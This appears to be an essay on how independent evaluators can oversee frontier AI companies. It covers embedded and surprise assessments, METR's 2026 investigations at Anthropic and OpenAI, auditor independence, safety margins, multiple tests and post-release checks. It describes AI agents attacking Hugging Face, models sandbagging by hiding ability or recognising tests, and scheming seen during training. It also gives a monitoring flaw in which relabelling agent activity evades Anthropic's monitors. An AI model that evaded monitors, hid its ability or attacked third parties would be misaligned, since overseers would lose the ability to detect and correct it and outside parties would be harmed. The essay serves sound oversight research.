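In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own risk-assessment staff, and usually work in its offices. Outside testers normally get far less access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

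*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to time a visit. In an ad hoc assessment, the developer and evaluator agree on each visit separately. This is easy to set up and useful for trying out new methods. But the developer controls whether a visit happens, and can invite the evaluator when it expects a good result.

Periodic assessments follow a fixed schedule, so the developer can't skip a bad quarter, and evaluators can check whether it repaired earlier faults. However, the schedule also gives the developer time to tidy its documents and coach its staff. If evaluators come every 13 weeks and stay for three, and the developer's monitoring breaks on a random day, it will take an average of nearly four weeks for evaluators to be in the building. A developer that weakens its monitoring on purpose can do so the day after they leave,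 and has ten weeks until they return.

An event-based assessment starts when something important changes, such as a jump in capability, new permissions for internal AI agents or a serious incident. This directs scarce evaluators to where risk has grown. But only the company can see many of these events, so evaluators depend on it to report them, and it could describe a large jump as a routine update. Some triggers, such as an incident, may also come only after harm has occurred.

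In an unannounced assessment, the developer knows only that a visit could come within an agreed period. It can't stage much, and it has a reason to keep up good habits all the time. Charnock and colleagues cite examples from nuclear safeguards, drug factories and restaurant kitchens. Surprise visits are burdensome at an AI company because evaluators need security vetting, company laptops and supervision, and the company may have to find staff at short notice or even pause a training run. Surprise adds little when the company couldn't have changed the evidence, or when nothing depends on the result, as in the Danish hospital trial.

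Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously. The companies change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a finding can soon be out of date. Resident evaluators can follow a repair until it works and begin investigating an incident without negotiating a new contract. American regulators already do this in other industries. They keep at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

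The preference for continuous assessment rests on argument and analogy, because nobody has compared it with periodic assessment at AI companies. The air-pollution records offer some support, since Zou found no six-day cycle in pollution around monitors that ran every day.

A permanent team would also make surprise inspections much easier. Once evaluators have their laptops and clearances, they can decide in the morning which logs to read that afternoon. The company would know they were in the building but not what they would look at.

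When evaluators are continuously present, staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Evaluators may also grow too friendly with the company over the years. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company could review the findings.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

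In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Changing a single setting could give an agent's activity a different label, which would let it escape the monitoring. METR said this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The employee also found a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

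A test of the model alone would not have found either problem. But the pilot covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring, and METR's report described no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix the flaws.

The investigation at OpenAI that summer was shorter and much harder. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee worked there for six days to find out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned for two days but let them return twice. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Semafor. So they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

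The investigators also couldn't query the main model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can use that statement to judge how much the redactions matter, but not to learn what the investigators would have found with more access.

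METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two people found unknown flaws within three weeks, which is good evidence that embedded evaluators find things the companies have missed. It doesn't show that their presence makes a company behave better, which the Gujarat trial did show for factories.

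### What became of the September promises

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators employee-like access. By late November, both companies had begun providing this access, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

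OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

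Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assignment for six people inside OpenAI, the longest with a published length. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own training or that of their successors. The table compares Apollo's terms, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes them, with METR's at Anthropic.

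| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Staff they can talk to | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can't block it, but can ask for removals in narrow categories | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

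Apollo's terms leave more room for gaming. A company that knows which claims, models and months the evaluators will examine can tell what will escape examination. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, but it may withhold data to protect security or intellectual property, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason applied. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

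Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise, a conclusion that seems right based on the published terms.

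Approved lists matter because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff think talking to them is dangerous.

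Even good access doesn't rule out deliberate deception. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they could rule out serious deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

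### Who picks the evaluator, and who pays

A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. A lenient auditor can help the developer without lying, by asking fewer questions. If strict auditors lose clients, lenient ones will gradually gain market share, even if every auditor honestly reports what it finds.

Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois' Senate Bill 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the bill's rules on safety frameworks. This stops a developer from inviting auditors only in years when it expects to do well. But the developer normally chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old rules.

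Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors to set their own criteria instead of just checking the measures a company has picked. They propose a body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, which would provide some of the oversight that repeat measurements provided in Gujarat. They call for urgent work on how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

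Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the audit fee, though none of this shows that it will be lenient.

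Donations avoid that problem. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But a donor-funded evaluator still depends on the company for access, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse access for the next. There may be too few evaluators to assign them at random, as Gujarat did, but developers could still pay a fixed levy into a common fund, and a public body could choose which evaluator assesses each developer. The evaluator would then have no reason to please the company, though it might want to please the public body.

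### A test line below the danger level

Better inspectors can't fix a badly designed rule. One way to improve the rule is to set the test threshold some distance below the dangerous level, so that a dangerous model still crosses it even if it scores a little below its true ability.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 60% of a set of tasks, and each test score has a typical random error of five points. A model exactly at the danger level will score below a line at 60 half the time, but below a line at 50 only about 2% of the time. If its developer runs the test five times and reports the lowest score, those chances rise to 97% and 11%. Setting the line ten points below the danger level therefore makes selective reporting much less useful. Scores may still bunch at 49, but a model whose true score is 49 is safe in this example.

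The margin must also cover progress between tests. If a model in training gains two points a month and is tested every three months, it uses up six of the margin's ten points before the next test. Continuous assessment would allow a smaller margin, which would delay fewer harmless models.

A margin fails when a model hides much of its ability. If the model hides 15 points, it will average 45 and score below the line at 50 about 84% of the time.

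A safety margin also lets a company whose model scores 52 argue, perhaps correctly, that the model is safe, because everyone knows the line is below the danger level. If the evaluator accepts 52 this time, the next company will ask for 54. OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect used margins when they added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Neither company had committed to a margin of a particular size, so outsiders can't tell whether the margins are shrinking.

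### Several measures in place of one

A developer that faces only one measure can improve whatever that measure does not capture. Perplexity, for example, does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a rule that also tested the finished model on difficult tasks would be harder to get around.

How a rule combines its measures matters as much as how many it has. The 2022 chip rule had two measures but covered only chips that met the thresholds for both, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one. Suppose an evaluator has three tests for a dangerous ability. Each catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent.

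| When the extra safeguards apply | Dangerous model caught | Safe model wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test flags the model | 99% | 14% |
| At least two tests flag it | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three tests flag it | 51% | About 0.01% |

For a catastrophic risk, the first rule is probably worth its false alarms. Developers will prefer the third, and may describe it as requiring stronger evidence. Averaging the three scores would also let a developer game the rule by offsetting a bad result with a very good one, as banks could with the credit scores in a pool of mortgages.

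The errors may also be related. If a model recognises all three tests and underperforms on each, running three is no better than running one. Evaluators should therefore choose measures that fail in different ways, for example by combining a test of the finished model with results from earlier stages of its training and records of what it did in ordinary internal work. The earlier results are particularly useful because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model can show signs of scheming partway through training that are no longer visible by the end.

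Using more measures also makes it easier for a company to play down bad results. A company that publishes 20 results can draw attention to the 18 good ones, so the rule has to specify beforehand which results count.

### Checks after release

Outcome checks examine what a model did, whereas tests before release only predict how it will behave. Outcome checks therefore work against a model that behaves well only during tests, just as road measurements exposed Volkswagen. They also reduced harm the most in He's simulation.

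But an outcome check gives a company a reason not to find its own incidents:

recorded incidents = real incidents × share of activity monitored × share of those incidents detected

Suppose a model causes 100 incidents. If the company monitors 60% of its activity and detects half the incidents there, it records 30. If it cuts monitoring to 30%, it records 15 and looks twice as safe. A mislabelling flaw like the one METR found at Anthropic could have the same effect without anyone intending it. One remedy is to copy the rule for missing power-plant data and count unmonitored activity as if it were as bad as the worst the company has recorded. Embedded evaluators could check how much of the activity the company monitors.

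Rare disasters are a harder problem, because a long safe record is weak evidence about a harm that would be disastrous even once. If a company with perfect monitoring sees no serious incident in a million uses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three in a million. Over a billion uses, that would be 3,000 incidents.

Releasing a model to a small group first can limit the damage while evidence comes in. But it also lets a developer choose careful customers, whose good record is weak evidence of what criminals will do with the model later.

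### Judging the whole risk

A regulator or company could also drop the fixed threshold and decide case by case whether the risk is acceptable, based on the test scores, safeguards, incident record and evaluators' opinions together. Developers would then have no exact threshold to aim for, and vague rules reduced clustering somewhat in He's simulation. The people deciding can also discount a suspiciously good result or notice a risk that none of the measures covers.

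The same freedom lets a company persuade itself to release a dangerous model. Suppose each review independently has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing such a model. If the company asks for further study after each unfavourable review, up to three reviews in all, the chance of release rises from 20% to 49%. The company could make every request sincerely, because people look harder for mistakes in conclusions they don't want.

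How well discretion works depends a lot on who has it. Inspectors in Gujarat used it to find the dirtiest factories, but New York's teachers lifted borderline students over the pass mark. An AI company that judges its own model is more like the teachers, and it has far more money at stake.

Discretion is safer if it can only make a rule stricter. Officials or evaluators could then impose stricter requirements on a model below a public threshold but could not exempt a model above it. The European Commission's power to designate models below its compute threshold adds discretion in this direction. But a bad threshold will hold up some harmless models until someone openly changes it, and developers will press for the power to make exceptions. Evaluators with access to the internal discussion could at least report when a company had kept asking until it got the answer it wanted.

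In the table, F marks entries based on how real companies, officials or models behaved, S marks those based on simulation, and A marks those based on argument.

| Design | Landing just under the line | Preparing for the test, or behaving well only while watched | False or selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, renewed questions | Little effect (A) | Stop memorised answers (F), but a model may still recognise a test (A) | Can hide a weak test (A) |
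| Random visits on private dates | Little effect (A) | Worked better than predictable visits on Chile's fish sellers (F), but no clear gain in Danish hospitals (F) | Catch a company that inflates its scores (S) |
| Independent evaluators with central pay and back-checks | Little effect (A) | Little effect if the company knows the date (A) | Cut false reports by about 80% in Gujarat (F) |
| Continuous presence | Little effect (A) | No six-day pollution cycle around daily monitors (F), but untested as a deterrent in AI | Lets evaluators compare claims with records (A), but they may grow too friendly (A) |
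| Test line below the danger level | Makes landing there less dangerous (A) | Fails if the model hides more than the margin (A) | Makes a lucky low score less useful (A) |
| Several measures | Help if any one can trigger the rule (A), but failed for chips when both had to (F) | Little help if the model recognises every test (A) | Leave more results to choose from unless the rule fixes them beforehand (A) |
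| Checks after release | Slightly fewer firms near the line (S) | Exposed Volkswagen's software (F) | Reward poor monitoring (A), and some air monitors ran less on days with bad-air forecasts (F) |
| Overall judgement | Somewhat fewer firms near a vague line (S) | Can discount a staged result (A) | Allows generous readings, as with New York's exam markers (F) |
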